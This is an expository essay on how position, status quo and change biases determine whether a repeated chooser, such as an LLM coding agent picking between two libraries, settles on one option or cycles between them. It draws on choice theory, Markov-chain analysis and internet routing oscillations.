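# When a biased chooser settles on one option and when it alternates between two

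## Repeated choice between two options: the question and its terms

In a repeated choice between two options, a person, an animal or a computer program picks between the same two things again and again. Factors other than the options' merits often affect the pick, such as the order in which the options appear, their names, and which one the chooser took last time. Economists and psychologists have studied such biases for decades, and researchers who test large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) now look for them too. Most of this work measures how strong a bias is at a single moment. A separate question is what the bias does over a long run of choices. It may keep the chooser on one option, possibly the worse one, or make the chooser alternate between the two.

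A software agent, a program in which a language model writes and edits code with little supervision, needs one of two libraries (packages of ready-made code), A or B, for its project. Both would work, but A is slightly better, even after counting the work of moving the project to it. Before every step, the agent receives a prompt (the text the model responds to) containing a description of both libraries and the question of which one the project should use. The agent's answers, in order, form its history. One agent's history is B, B, B, B and so on, which is stable but wrong. Another's is A, B, A, B, and the agent rewrites the project each time. A third agent's history is an irregular mixture, such as A, A, B, A, B, B, B, A. The libraries stay the same throughout all three histories.

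*Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) notes that models often have to choose languages, libraries and services when writing code, and cites earlier work in which models showed systematic preferences among them. But in actual programming, agents seldom reconsider these choices at every step. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025) examined code changes that agents had submitted to real projects and found that 29.5% of the submissions imported a library, but only 1.3% added a new dependency, meaning a package the project had not used before. The agent that weighs A against B at every step represents the less common case in which the choice recurs, for instance because each working session begins with a fresh review of the project.

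### Presentation and bias

The *presentation* is everything the agent sees apart from the two libraries: which one the prompt lists first, what labels they carry, and any record of the agent's earlier choices. Its counterpart in economic theory is the "frame" in *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (Salant and Rubinstein, 2008). The record doesn't fit neatly in this category because it can also contain information about the libraries' merits. A note that A broke the tests last week contains such information, unlike a note saying only that the agent chose B.

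If the project runs on B when the prompt arrives, B is the *current option* and A, which the agent could switch to, is the *proposed option*. The options swap these roles whenever the agent switches, so after a switch to A, A is current and B is proposed, even though neither library has changed.

An agent with a *position bias* tends to pick whichever option is in a certain position in the list, such as first. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, describe the ideal as permutation invariance, meaning that performance should stay about the same when the options are shuffled. They measure how far a model falls short of this by putting the correct answer in each position in turn, over thousands of multiple-choice questions, and subtracting the model's accuracy at its worst position from its accuracy at its best. The check is simpler with two libraries,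 A and B. In an *order-swap test*, a tester asks once with A first and once with B first, and compares the answers.

*Status quo bias* is a tendency to favour an option because it is the current one. Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, tested for it by giving students two versions of the same problem. In one version, the student inherits a sum of money and chooses among several investments, none of them already held. In the other, a significant part of the inheritance is already in one of those investments, and the wording rules out taxes and commissions as a reason to leave it there. If more students pick an investment when some of the money is already in it, they are showing status quo bias.

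*Change bias* is the opposite tendency, to favour an option because it is the proposed one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) scores bias from −1 to 1, and a negative score on its status quo test means that the model leans towards change. To check the library agent for either bias, a tester can use a *label-swap test*, asking the same question twice and exchanging the labels "current" and "proposed" the second time. An agent that judges by merit names the same library both times. An agent with a strong status quo bias names whichever library is labelled "current", and one with a strong change bias names whichever is labelled "proposed".

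The effect of an option's position is easy to confuse with the effect of labeling it the status quo. If every prompt lists the current library first, an agent that always picks the first item looks the same as one with a status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire always listed the status quo option first in its status quo versions. Malberg and colleagues reversed the order of the options in a random half of their tests.

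### Reversal, cycling and switch rate

A *reversal* is a single return to an option the agent gave up earlier. With only two libraries, the agent's first switch takes it to a library it has not yet chosen, and every later switch is a reversal. *Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (2026) describes a reversal by a coding agent that spent many rounds revising a program that plays a seller in a persuasion game. In successive versions, the seller skipped a low-quality product, recommended it, then skipped it again. The coding agent stopped the switching by adding a new condition.

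*Cycling* is sustained alternation (A, B, A, B) with no new information to justify it. The alternation must be sustained because a single reversal may be the correction of a mistake. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) uses the word more loosely, for any added line of code that is identical to one deleted earlier in the same lineage, so a single restored line counts. The condition about information excludes movement that has a reason. The Alignment Forum post *Consistencies as meta preferences* gives the example of a person who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and spends weekends in San Jose, and who therefore has good reason to keep moving between them. Likewise, an agent that switches from A to B when a new release of A breaks the project, then returns when the following release repairs it, is responding to events.

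The *switch rate* is the share of successive choices that differ from the one before. A history of *n* choices has *n* − 1 places where a switch could occur, so the rate is the number of switches divided by *n* − 1. *Influence of an Intermediate Option on the Description-Experience Gap and Information Search* uses the same ratio for people who sample options before deciding. For eight steps of the library project:

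| History | Switches | Switch rate | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, B, B, B, B, B, B, B | 0 of 7 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B | 7 of 7 | 1 | 6 |
| A, A, B, A, B, B, B, A | 4 of 7 | 0.57 | 3 |

An agent that tossed a fair coin at every step would switch about half the time, so chance can easily account for the third row's switch rate of 0.57 over eight steps. The perfect alternation in the second row needs another explanation, because a fair coin would produce all seven switches, each with a probability of one half, only once in 128 tries on average.

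A count of reversals can fail to show how long an alternation lasts. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026), a paper on coding agents that make needless changes, counts the code elements that are present at one turn, absent at a later one and present again after that. It counts each element once, however many times the element disappears and returns. The import lines for A and B would therefore add two to the total whether the agent alternated for four steps or four hundred.

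### Inconsistency across presentations and reversal over time

Suppose the library agent fails an order-swap test as badly as possible, always picking whichever option comes first. This agent won't necessarily alternate when it chooses repeatedly. If the prompt lists B first at every step, the agent picks B at every step, and its switch rate is zero. It produces A, B, A, B only if something swaps the order between steps, most likely a prompt that orders the options based on the agent's last choice.

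An agent is inconsistent across presentations if a different prompt would change its answer. It reverses over time if, in one actual history, a later answer contradicts an earlier one. We can infer reversal from inconsistency only if we know which presentations the agent sees and in what order.

In many tests of bias, the chooser has no history of earlier choices. Malberg and colleagues compare two answers from independent calls to the model, so neither answer can undo the other. In the first part of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire, no student saw two versions of the same question, so the comparison is between groups. The second part is closer to the library project because a student's first choice becomes the status quo for a later decision.

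The opposite mistake is also possible. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent with no position bias may answer A now and B later to the same prompt. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore measures agreement across repeats of the same prompt separately from agreement across presentations. A tester who asks only once in each order cannot tell a biased agent from one whose answers vary at random.

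### What cycling costs, and what a stable error hides

Suppose A saves five minutes of work per step and moving the project between libraries takes forty minutes. Over a hundred steps, an agent that stays with B loses 500 minutes compared with one that uses A throughout. An agent that alternates, starting with A, loses only 250 minutes from its fifty steps on B, but its 99 moves take another 3,960. More generally, if A saves *d* minutes per step and a move takes *c* minutes, then over *n* steps staying with B loses *nd* minutes and alternating loses *nd*/2 + (*n* − 1)*c*. Over a long run, alternating loses more time than staying with B whenever a move takes more than about half the time A saves in one step, even though the alternating agent picks the better library half the time.

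An agent can suffer this loss without being exploited. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), a diner with circular preferences among pizza toppings pays a penny to swap one slice for another, accepts two more swaps and ends up with the original slice. Keeping that slice and the penny would have been strictly better. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and other agents may also take advantage. Both examples involve three options. A fixed ranking cannot put A above B and B above A, so a cycle between two libraries requires something that differs from step to step.

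Inconsistency alone may do no harm. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue that there is little evidence that violations of coherence are harmful, or that people would fail to learn to avoid the harmful ones. If an agent picks B but would have picked A from a differently ordered list, the inconsistency does it no harm as long as the list stays the same, and its loss comes from using B.

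That second drawback is easy to overlook because B, B, B, B looks like a carefully considered decision, whereas alternation leaves behind rewritten code. Samuelson and Zeckhauser describe a colleague who ate a ham and cheese sandwich every working day for 26 years, ordered chicken salad one day, and ate chicken salad from then on. He switched once and never switched back, but we can learn little from this about which sandwich he would prefer if he compared them afresh.

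In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec give a reason to be cautious about orderly choices in general. They asked students whether they would buy various products at a price taken from the last two digits of their social security numbers, then asked for the most they would pay. The digits pulled the stated prices up or down, but the students still ranked similar products sensibly. Ariely and his coauthors argue that people fit later decisions to an arbitrary first one, which creates an "illusion of order".

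The same trap arises with language models when someone asks a model the same question several times and keeps the most frequent answer, on the theory that an unsure model would vary its answers. Althoubi (2026) examines this common technique in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. It fails on what Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a "self-consistent error", in which the model's default answer and all fifteen random samples agree in meaning and are wrong. The position of an option can produce such agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tests for this by shuffling the options and repeating the question fifty times in each order. If the library agent answers B fifty times to a prompt that lists B first, those answers cannot show whether it chose B for its merit or its position, but a single order-swap test can.

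### The kinds of evidence

Economic theory can prove which sequences of choices a given rule must produce and which it excludes, but not which rule a person or model follows. Experiments with people and animals record real choices, so they can show how often a chooser repeats its last pick or switches, although learning and changing needs also affect those rates. Order-swap tests of language models measure position bias but not how choices change over time. Label-swap tests also show whether a model favours the current option or avoids it.

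Experiments in which a model sees its own earlier answers most closely match the library agent's situation, because the last choice becomes part of the next prompt. Records of coding agents contain real cases of agents undoing and redoing work. But when an agent switches from A to B and back to A, it may be unclear from the log whether a bias, a failed test or a new instruction caused the change.

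## When a biased chooser settles and when it alternates

An agent that always picks the first item in a fixed list never switches, and we can extend this to every other bias by reasoning alone. Suppose the library agent is deterministic, meaning that the same prompt always produces the same answer, and has no memory beyond the prompt. It can then alternate only if the prompt changes between steps, for example if the labels depend on its last choice.

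### The four possible rules

If the labels "current" and "proposed" are all that changes, the agent sees only two prompts, one with A as the current option and one with B. Its behaviour depends entirely on how it answers each, which leaves four possible rules:

| Rule | Answer when A is current | Answer when B is current | Choices if the project starts on A | Choices if the project starts on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
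| Always A | A | A | A, A, A, A | A, A, A, A |
| Always B | B | B | B, B, B, B | B, B, B, B |
| Keep | A | B | A, A, A, A | B, B, B, B |
| Switch | B | A | B, A, B, A | A, B, A, B |

Only the switch rule cycles. It is the most extreme form of change bias, just as the keep rule is the most extreme form of status quo bias. The same four rules appear in digital electronics, where a circuit that stores a single bit can set, reset, hold or toggle it.

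Apesteguia and Ballester (2007), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior*, describe both the keep rule and the switch rule in an economic model where each choice becomes the reference point for the next. They consider endless switching inconsistent with even minimal rationality, and state a condition on preferences that rules it out. Their chooser is myopic, meaning it decides without considering how today's choice will affect tomorrow's. The library agent is also myopic if it treats every prompt as a separate question, whereas an agent that foresaw its return to A might never leave A.

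A longer record allows more patterns. If the prompt shows the last two choices, the agent can follow a rule such as "leave a library after using it twice", which produces A, A, B, B, A, A, B, B. But with a record of any fixed length, a deterministic agent must eventually settle on one library or repeat a loop, because there are only finitely many possible records, and when one recurs, the agent makes the same choices that followed it before.

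### How strong the bias has to be

An agent with a real bias also takes merit into account. Suppose A is better than B by *d*, and the agent adds a bonus *b* to whichever option is proposed. A negative *b* penalizes the proposed option, which represents status quo bias. The agent picks the option with the higher total.

When A is current, B gets the bonus, and the agent leaves A if *b* is greater than *d*. When B is current, A gets the bonus on top of its real advantage, and the agent leaves B if *d* + *b* is greater than zero, which means that *b* is greater than −*d*. There are therefore three outcomes. The agent cycles if *b* exceeds *d*, settles on A if *b* lies between −*d* and *d*, and stays wherever it began if *b* is below −*d*. (At the exact boundaries the scores tie, and the outcome depends on how the agent breaks ties.) With *d* = 0.3:

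| Bonus for the proposed option | When A is current | When B is current | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A 0.3, B 0.5: picks B | A 0.8, B 0: picks A | Cycles |
| 0.1 | A 0.3, B 0.1: picks A | A 0.4, B 0: picks A | Settles on A |
| −0.5 | A 0.3, B −0.5: picks A | A −0.2, B 0: picks B | Stays where it began |

A bonus for the proposed option does not produce the "always B" rule because it helps A as often as it helps B. A position bias can produce it. If B is always second in the list and the agent gives that place a bonus of 0.5, B scores 0.5 against A's 0.3 at every step, whichever library is current. The agent then makes a stable error by picking B every time, whereas the same bonus causes cycling when it goes to the proposed option.

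The thresholds also depend on how close the two options are in quality. If A and B are equally good, any positive bonus for the proposed option is enough to start a cycle. A change bias that has no effect when one library is clearly better can therefore cause endless switching when the two are nearly equal.

Two biases together can make an agent alternate between options when neither would alone. Suppose A scores 0.3 and B scores 0 before any bonus. B's place in the list adds 0.25 to its score, and whichever option is proposed gets an extra 0.1. Neither bonus alone is enough to overcome A's lead. With both, B scores 0.35 against 0.3 when A is current, so the agent moves to B. A then becomes the proposed option and scores 0.4 against B's 0.25, so the agent moves back. The agent alternates because the position bias reduces A's lead to 0.05, which is less than the bonus for the proposed option.

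### The order of the list

A position bias can also become a change bias if the order of options in the prompt depends on the last choice. Many people would naturally list the current library first and the alternative second. An agent that always picks the second item would then switch every time, so it would alternate between the two. If A always came first, the same agent would keep picking B. The table gives the result for an agent whose position bias is strong enough to override merit.

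| Order of the list | Agent that picks the first item | Agent that picks the second item |
|---|---|---|
| A first at every step | A every time | B every time |
| Current option first | Stays where it began | Alternates |
| Proposed option first | Alternates | Stays where it began |
| Order reversed at every step | Alternates | Alternates |
| Random order at every step | Irregular mixture | Irregular mixture |

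When software reverses the order of the options on a schedule, the agent alternates even though its last choice has no influence on the next. Its history looks exactly like that of an agent with a change bias, but a tester can tell the two apart by overriding one answer. If the agent has just picked A and the tester installs B instead, an agent responding to the schedule will still pick B next. An agent with a change bias will pick A, because A is now the proposed option.

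Randomizing the order of the options is a common precaution against position bias, and it works well when each question needs only one answer. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a related method for language models that judge candidate solutions in pairs. The judge compares each pair in both orders, as in an order-swap test, and a verdict counts only if the two answers agree. If they disagree, the winner is drawn at random. This is fair to both candidates in a single comparison. But if the library agent repeated the procedure at every step and its position bias were total, the two answers would always disagree. The agent would then choose at random each time and switch options at about half of the steps. Making the draw once and recording the result would avoid this.

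### Adding chance

Language models are only roughly deterministic. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word), and at temperature zero it should always choose the most likely one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which a model answered one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

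The company traces the variation to the number of requests a server handles together, which affects how the server rounds its arithmetic. After the researchers replaced the software responsible, all 1,000 answers were the same. The same input therefore did give the same output, but the input included other people's requests, which no user can see.

This kind of noise matters most when the agent is nearly undecided. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that it has a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, and a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. The temperature setting also has no effect on some models. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's R1, given the same problem twice at a nominal temperature of zero, reached the same correct answer by two different derivations.

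The variation affects some models' actions more than others'. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) ran older models five times per question at temperature zero and counted the distinct sequences of actions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.0, so they took the same actions on every run of a question, while GPT-5 averaged 1.4 and Llama 3.1 70B 2.3.

To allow for chance, let *a* be the probability that the agent leaves A when A is current, and *c* the probability that it leaves B when B is current (*c* no longer stands for the cost of a move). This is a two-state Markov chain, a process with two states in which the next state depends only on the present one. Mousavi and Reynolds, in *Monitoring Markov Dependent Observations with a Log-Likelihood Based CUSUM*, apply the same model to factory inspection, where each item is either defective or not. Their formulas give the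 agent's long-run share of steps on B as *a*/(*a* + *c*) and the correlation between successive choices as 1 − *a* − *c*. A correlation of −1 means strict alternation, and 0 means the last choice does not help to predict the next.

The agent is on A for *c*/(*a* + *c*) of its steps and leaves with probability *a*. It is on B for the remaining *a*/(*a* + *c*) and leaves with probability *c*. The switch rate is therefore *ac*/(*a* + *c*) + *ac*/(*a* + *c*) = 2*ac*/(*a* + *c*).

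Under a fixed presentation, the agent has the same probability *q* of picking B whichever library it used last. Leaving A means picking B, so *a* = *q*, and leaving B means picking A, so *c* = 1 − *q*. The two add up to 1, the correlation is 0, and the switch rate is 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most one half. An agent that picks B 90% of the time has a switch rate of 0.18. It switches this often only because its rare picks of A are usually followed by B.

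An agent that leaves either library with probability 0.8 has a switch rate of 0.8 and a correlation of −0.6. It would make seven switches in a row about one time in five, compared with one in 128 for a fair coin. In a long history, the switch rate can exceed one half only if *a* + *c* exceeds 1, which cannot happen with a fixed presentation.

A lower rate does not rule out a change bias. If *a* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.9, the agent spends a quarter of its time on B and switches on 45% of steps. A fixed presentation with the same split between A and B would produce switches on 37.5%. The ratio of the two rates is 1.2, which equals *a* + *c*, so a tester can estimate this sum from a long history alone.

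Measures that ignore the order of answers cannot detect alternation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) defines a "flip rate" for AI judges as the share of repeated verdicts that differ from the most common one. The histories A, A, A, A, B, B, B, B and A, B, A, B, A, B, A, B both have a flip rate of one half, but the first contains one switch and the second seven.

Treating successive choices as independent when they are not can also be a mistake. Mousavi and Reynolds examined a standard chart for monitoring defects that gives a false alarm about once in 29,000 items if the items are independent. With a correlation of just 0.05, false alarms came about once in 17,000. A status quo bias likewise bunches an agent's choices, so a long run of B may look like a growing preference for B when nothing has changed.

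### What a label-swap test predicts

A label-swap test gives the same information as the correlation. Let *E*, the label effect, be the probability that the agent picks A when A is proposed, minus the probability that it picks A when A is current. If A is proposed, then B is current, and picking A means leaving B, which has probability *c*. If A is current, picking A means staying, which has probability 1 − *a*. So

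*E* = *c* − (1 − *a*) = *a* + *c* − 1.

The correlation is 1 − *a* − *c*, which is −*E*. The agent that leaves either library with probability 0.8, for example, picks A 80% of the time when A is proposed and 20% of the time when it is current. Its label effect is 0.6 and its correlation is −0.6. A tester can therefore use many separate pairs of questions to predict how strongly an agent will alternate, without observing any history.

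The algebra is exact, but the prediction depends on the test prompts resembling those in the actual run, and on the last choice being the only part of the history that affects the next choice. An agent that also sees its reasons for the last three switches may behave quite differently from one that sees only the word "current".

### Hidden memory and changing facts

A chooser with its own memory can alternate even if its visible input never changes. A toggle flip-flop, for example, is a circuit that stores one bit and inverts it at each tick of a clock while its input signal stays constant. A language model that starts afresh at every step has no such memory, but the software around it might, for instance in a file of notes. If the model reads those notes, they are part of the presentation, and a tester who looks only at the question will miss them. Sending the complete saved prompt to a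 fresh copy of the model several times would show whether the prompt alone accounts for the answers.

The options can also change. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes how this happened on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In its example, two identical links, A and B, connect two regions of the network. Each router (a machine that forwards data) sends its traffic over the link with the shorter delay, averaged over ten seconds. If most traffic is using A, queues build up there and its measured delay rises. All the routers then move their traffic to B at the same time, so B becomes congested while A empties. The alternation continues until traffic falls, and at any moment half the capacity between the regions goes unused.

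In the threshold model, A's advantage *d* is negative while A is in use and positive while B is in use. The routers have no bias towards change. Each move responds to a real delay, so this is not cycling in the strict sense, although it is just as wasteful. A project that alternated between two online services that each slowed down under heavy use could have the same history. Swapping the labels while holding the measured delays constant would show whether bias or real delays caused the alternation, since only a biased agent would change its answer.

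In July 1987, the engineers introduced a remedy that made the routers respond less sharply to busy lines. On a network of ordinary 56-kilobit lines, the routers had been able to rate a busy line 20 times worse than a lightly loaded one. Under the new system, they could rate it no worse than a route with two additional links. The software also averaged each measurement with earlier ones and limited how much a line's reported rating could change in one update, so traffic left a busy line gradually.

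### What each pattern costs

The earlier comparison of losses also applies to these scores. When A is better by 0.3, staying on B loses 0.30 per step. Cycling loses 0.20 per step if the penalty for each move is 0.05, and 0.35 if it is 0.20. The agent in this example ignores this penalty when it chooses.

Chance makes the difference less stark. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) represents AI judges with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons in which an option's probability of winning rises smoothly with its lead in quality. The library agent can follow a similar curve. Let its probability of picking A be 1/(1 + *e*^(−5*x*)), where *x* is A's total lead after any bonus. The 5 sets how sharply the agent responds to a difference in score and is an arbitrary choice. With *d* = 0.3, the long-run results are:

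| Bias | Share of steps on A | Switch rate | Correlation | Loss per step, move costs 0.05 | Loss per step, move costs 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed option +0.5 | 57% | 0.84 | −0.71 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Proposed option +0.1 | 77% | 0.41 | −0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Proposed option −0.5 | 94% | 0.03 | 0.71 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| B's place in the list +0.5 | 27% | 0.39 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The agent with the status quo bias (−0.5) does best by far. Without chance, it would stay on B forever if it started there. With chance, it leaves B on about 27% of the steps it spends there but leaves A on fewer than 2%, so it soon finds A, the better library, and mostly stays there. With a stronger bias (a bonus of −1.5), the agent would again get stuck on B, waiting about 400 steps on average before leaving.

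### Two remedies that can lock in the worse option

One way to stop the cycling is to have the agent switch only if the proposed option's score is higher by more than some margin *m*. This has the same effect as reducing the bonus from *b* to *b* − *m*. The cycling stops once *m* is greater than *b* − *d*, but if *m* is greater than *b* + *d*, an agent that starts on B never leaves.

With *d* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.5, any margin between 0.2 and 0.8 makes the agent settle on A from either starting point. With a margin of 0.1 the agent keeps alternating, and with a margin of 0.9 an agent that starts on B stays there. The range narrows as the options get closer in value. If A is better by only 0.05, the margin has to lie between 0.45 and 0.55.

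Choosing a margin in that range requires an estimate of both merit and bias, which ordinary choices may not provide. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that a judge's comparisons alone cannot separate the quality of the candidates from the judge's taste in presentation. Likewise, if an agent chooses B four times in a row from a list in fixed order, it could be unbiased with B better by 0.2, or it could be biased with A better by 0.3 and B's position adding a bonus of 0.5.

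The real loss from moving is a sounder basis for a margin, but it justifies only a small margin in a long project. If a move loses 0.20 and A gains 0.30 a step, the gain makes up for the loss within one step. Spread over a hundred remaining steps, the same loss justifies a margin of only 0.002.

A ban on returning to an abandoned option also stops the cycle, since it allows only one switch between two libraries. The agent's final choice then depends on where it started. With a bonus of 0.5 for the proposed option, an agent that starts on B moves to A and stays there, while one that starts on A moves to B and can't go back. If each move adds 0.05 to the loss, the ban raises the loss of the agent that started on A from 0.20 a step to 0.30. The ban would also prevent a justified return, such as when a new release fixes the fault that made the agent leave A.

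A temporary ban does less damage. An agent that has to wait ten steps between switches still spends half its time on each library, but it loses 0.20 on a move only once every ten steps. Its average loss is 0.17 a step, compared with 0.35 for unrestricted cycling and 0.30 for permanent use of B.

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* uses double questioning, which suggests another approach if the agent keeps its current option instead of drawing at random. The agent answers under both arrangements of the labels and moves only if the proposed option wins both times. As long as A is better and the labels are the only source of bias, B can never win both, so the agent never leaves A and cannot cycle. It moves from B to A whenever *d* is greater than the size of the bonus, whether the bonus is positive or negative. The rule doesn't require estimating the bias in advance. But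 if the bias is larger than *d*, an agent that starts on B stays there even though A is better.

### An example from internet routing

Internet engineers have used a version of the keep rule for years. The separate networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes. A router with several paths to the same destination compares them on a series of criteria, and if they are still tied near the end, it compares identification numbers. Chen and Sangli (2007), in *Avoid BGP Best Path Transitions from One External to Another*, point out that these numbers are effectively random for the router. They propose that when two external paths are still tied at that stage, the router should keep the one it is already using.

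An arbitrary tie-break can sustain an oscillation, as in this example. Router R3 has two external paths, *a* and *b*. Router R1 relays routes to R3 from the rest of their network, including a third path, *c*.

1. While R3 has *c* on its list, *c* eliminates *b*, because both run through the same neighbouring network and that network ranks *c* higher. R3 uses *a*.
2. R1 receives *a* from R3, prefers it to *c*, and withdraws *c* from R3.
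3. With *c* gone, *b* is back in contention. It ties with *a* until the identification numbers, where *b* wins, so R3 switches to *b*.
4. R1 now compares *b* with *c*, prefers *c*, and sends it to R3 again, which restarts the process.

Paths *a* and *b* stay the same throughout, but R3's previous choice changes the list it chooses from. Under the proposed rule, R3 keeps *a* at the third step and the oscillation ends. Engineers had already used the method after a similar case on the BBN/Genuity network in 1998.

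The rule is much safer than a general margin because it applies only to ties. If a new path is better on any of the earlier criteria, the router still switches. Chen and Sangli also exclude cases where the tie-break may reflect a deliberate choice. For example, two parallel connections to the same router share an identification number, and their addresses may have been chosen to determine which one is used.

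However, the rule can make the path in use depend on which one arrived first, an effect that Chen and Sangli call "non-determinism". They report no harm from it in practice, and administrators can remove it by setting explicit preferences. The rule also does not prevent some other permanent oscillations.

*BGP Wedgies* (Griffin and Huston, 2005) describes how routing can settle on an unintended route. A customer network has a main provider and a backup provider. When the main link fails, traffic moves to the backup, as intended. But after engineers repair the main link, the traffic may stay on the backup. This can happen because a network further along prefers routes from its own customers, and the backup route now reaches it through one of them. To restore the intended route, the customer has to cut the backup link while it is carrying traffic.

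This lock-in comes from the preferences of several networks and does not require Chen and Sangli's rule, but the same intervention would help diagnose the library agent. If its history is B, B, B, B, a tester can install A for one step. An agent that follows the keep rule will stay with A, while one that follows the "always B" rule will return to B immediately. In routing, one intervention is not always enough. Griffin and Huston give a case with two backup providers in which cutting one backup link moves the traffic to the other, so the customer has to cut both at once.

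## What economic theory proves about cycles

If an agent's choice between two libraries depends only on which one is current, it can follow four rules, and only one of them, always switching, produces cycling. Economists have worked out which assumptions about preferences exclude that rule, and most are versions of status quo bias. With three or more options, however, a chooser can favour the status quo in every comparison of two options and still cycle.

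### Choices that depend on a frame

An ordinary choice function in economics takes a set of options and returns one of them. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, add a frame as a second input. A frame is any part of the presentation that affects the choice but has no bearing on a rational assessment of the options, such as the order of a list, the option a shop marks as the default, or the number of advertisements for each product. A matchmaker who picks different husbands for two women is not showing a framing effect, because the matches are different outcomes.

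In their model of a default option, each option *x* has a utility *u*(*x*), and the default gets an extra amount *β*(*x*). The chooser keeps the default if its total is at least as high as the utility of every other option, and otherwise takes the option with the highest utility. A positive *β* represents status quo bias, since the chooser then leaves the default only for an option whose utility is higher by more than *β*. Utility therefore rises with every switch, so the chooser can never return to an option it has left.

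A negative *β* doesn't produce cycling either. Suppose library A has a utility of 0.3, B has 0, and *β* is −0.5. With A as the default, A's total is −0.2, which is lower than B's 0, so the chooser takes the option with the highest utility, which is A again. The earlier threshold model cycles with the same numbers because it picks the higher total. Apart from ties, the default model excludes cycling by construction, so it cannot represent a strong change bias.

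An observer who ignores the frame cannot tell the keep rule from the switch rule. Salant and Rubinstein collect all the options that a chooser picks from a set under at least one frame. Under either rule, this collection contains both A and B. Their results imply that the collection looks like the choices of someone indifferent between them.

### The last choice as the next reference point

Salant and Rubinstein take the frame as given, whereas Apesteguia and Ballester let the chooser's behaviour determine it by making each choice the reference point for the next. Their chooser has a separate ranking of the options for each possible reference point, and another for choices made without one.

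A chain of choices from a fixed set is cyclical if the chooser's next pick can be the option it started from. The chain is strict if, at some point, the chooser would definitely leave the option it has. The notation *c*(*X*, *x*) means what the chooser picks from the set *X* when *x* is the reference point. In the paper's Examples 4.2 and 4.3, *X* contains only *x* and *y*. Example 4.2 is the switch rule, with *c*(*X*, *x*) = *y* and *c*(*X*, *y*) = *x*. Example 4.3 is the keep rule, with *c*(*X*, *x*) = *x* and *c*(*X*, *y*) = *y*.

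The switch rule produces a chain that is both cyclical and strict. The keep rule's chain is trivially cyclical, since the chooser always ends where it started, but it isn't strict because the chooser never wants to leave. Without a reference point, the chooser in each example would accept either option. The examples differ only in whether the reference point favors keeping or switching.

Apesteguia and Ballester exclude the switch rule with a condition called Status Quo, which they take from the economist Giraud. For any *x* and *y*:

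x ≽_y y ⇒ x ≽_x y

Here x ≽_y y means that *x* is at least as good as *y* when *y* is the reference point. If someone who has *y* would accept *x* in its place, they must still consider *x* at least as good as *y* once they have *x*.

Their Theorem 4.7 connects this condition to observed choices. It uses two standard consistency requirements, both applied with the reference point held fixed. Property α requires that an option chosen from a set also be chosen from any subset that contains it. Property β requires that if two options are both acceptable choices from a set, then in any larger set containing that set, either both are acceptable or neither is. According to the theorem, a chooser satisfies α and β and has no strict cycle between two options if and only if a collection of complete rankings, one for each reference point, explains its choices and satisfies Status Quo.

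The main step of the proof shows that every failure of Status Quo produces a strict two-step cycle, and that every such cycle comes from a failure of Status Quo. Status Quo fails when *x* is at least as good as *y* from the standpoint of *y*, but *y* is strictly better from the standpoint of *x*. The chooser may then move from *y* to *x*, and will certainly move back. In the threshold model, where A is better by *d* and the proposed option gets a bonus of *b*, Status Quo holds exactly when *b* is less than *d*.

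The theorem excludes only strict cycles. A chooser who is indifferent between *x* and *y* from both standpoints can alternate between them forever without contradicting it. Apesteguia and Ballester give an example in which the chooser may stay with *x*, stay with *y* or keep moving between them. An agent that considers two libraries equal and breaks ties in favour of the proposed one satisfies Status Quo but still rewrites the project at every step.

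With more than two options, the condition has to cover whole sequences of exchanges. Sugden's extended version applies to any sequence of options *s*₀, *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ in which the chooser would accept each option in exchange for the one before it. It requires that a chooser who has reached *s*ₙ consider it at least as good as *s*₀. By Theorem 4.8, α, β and the absence of strict cycles of any length are together equivalent to rankings that satisfy this condition. The proof takes more work because the condition compares options two at a time, whereas the whole set is available at every step of a sequence.

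### What status quo bias excludes

These theorems establish which preferences are free of strict cycles, but not whether a biased chooser has such preferences. *Rational choice with status quo bias* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2005) defines the bias through a set of axioms, which Apesteguia and Ballester restate. Under the central axiom, a chooser that picks *y* from a set when something else is the status quo also picks *y*, and only *y*, from the same set when *y* is the status quo.

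This excludes strict cycles. In a cyclical chain, the chooser picks every option at some point, including the first. By the axiom, it would keep any option it had picked, but in a strict cycle it would leave at least one of them. As long as the set of options stays the same, this chooser switches at most once. The words "and only *y*" also exclude alternation between equally good options.

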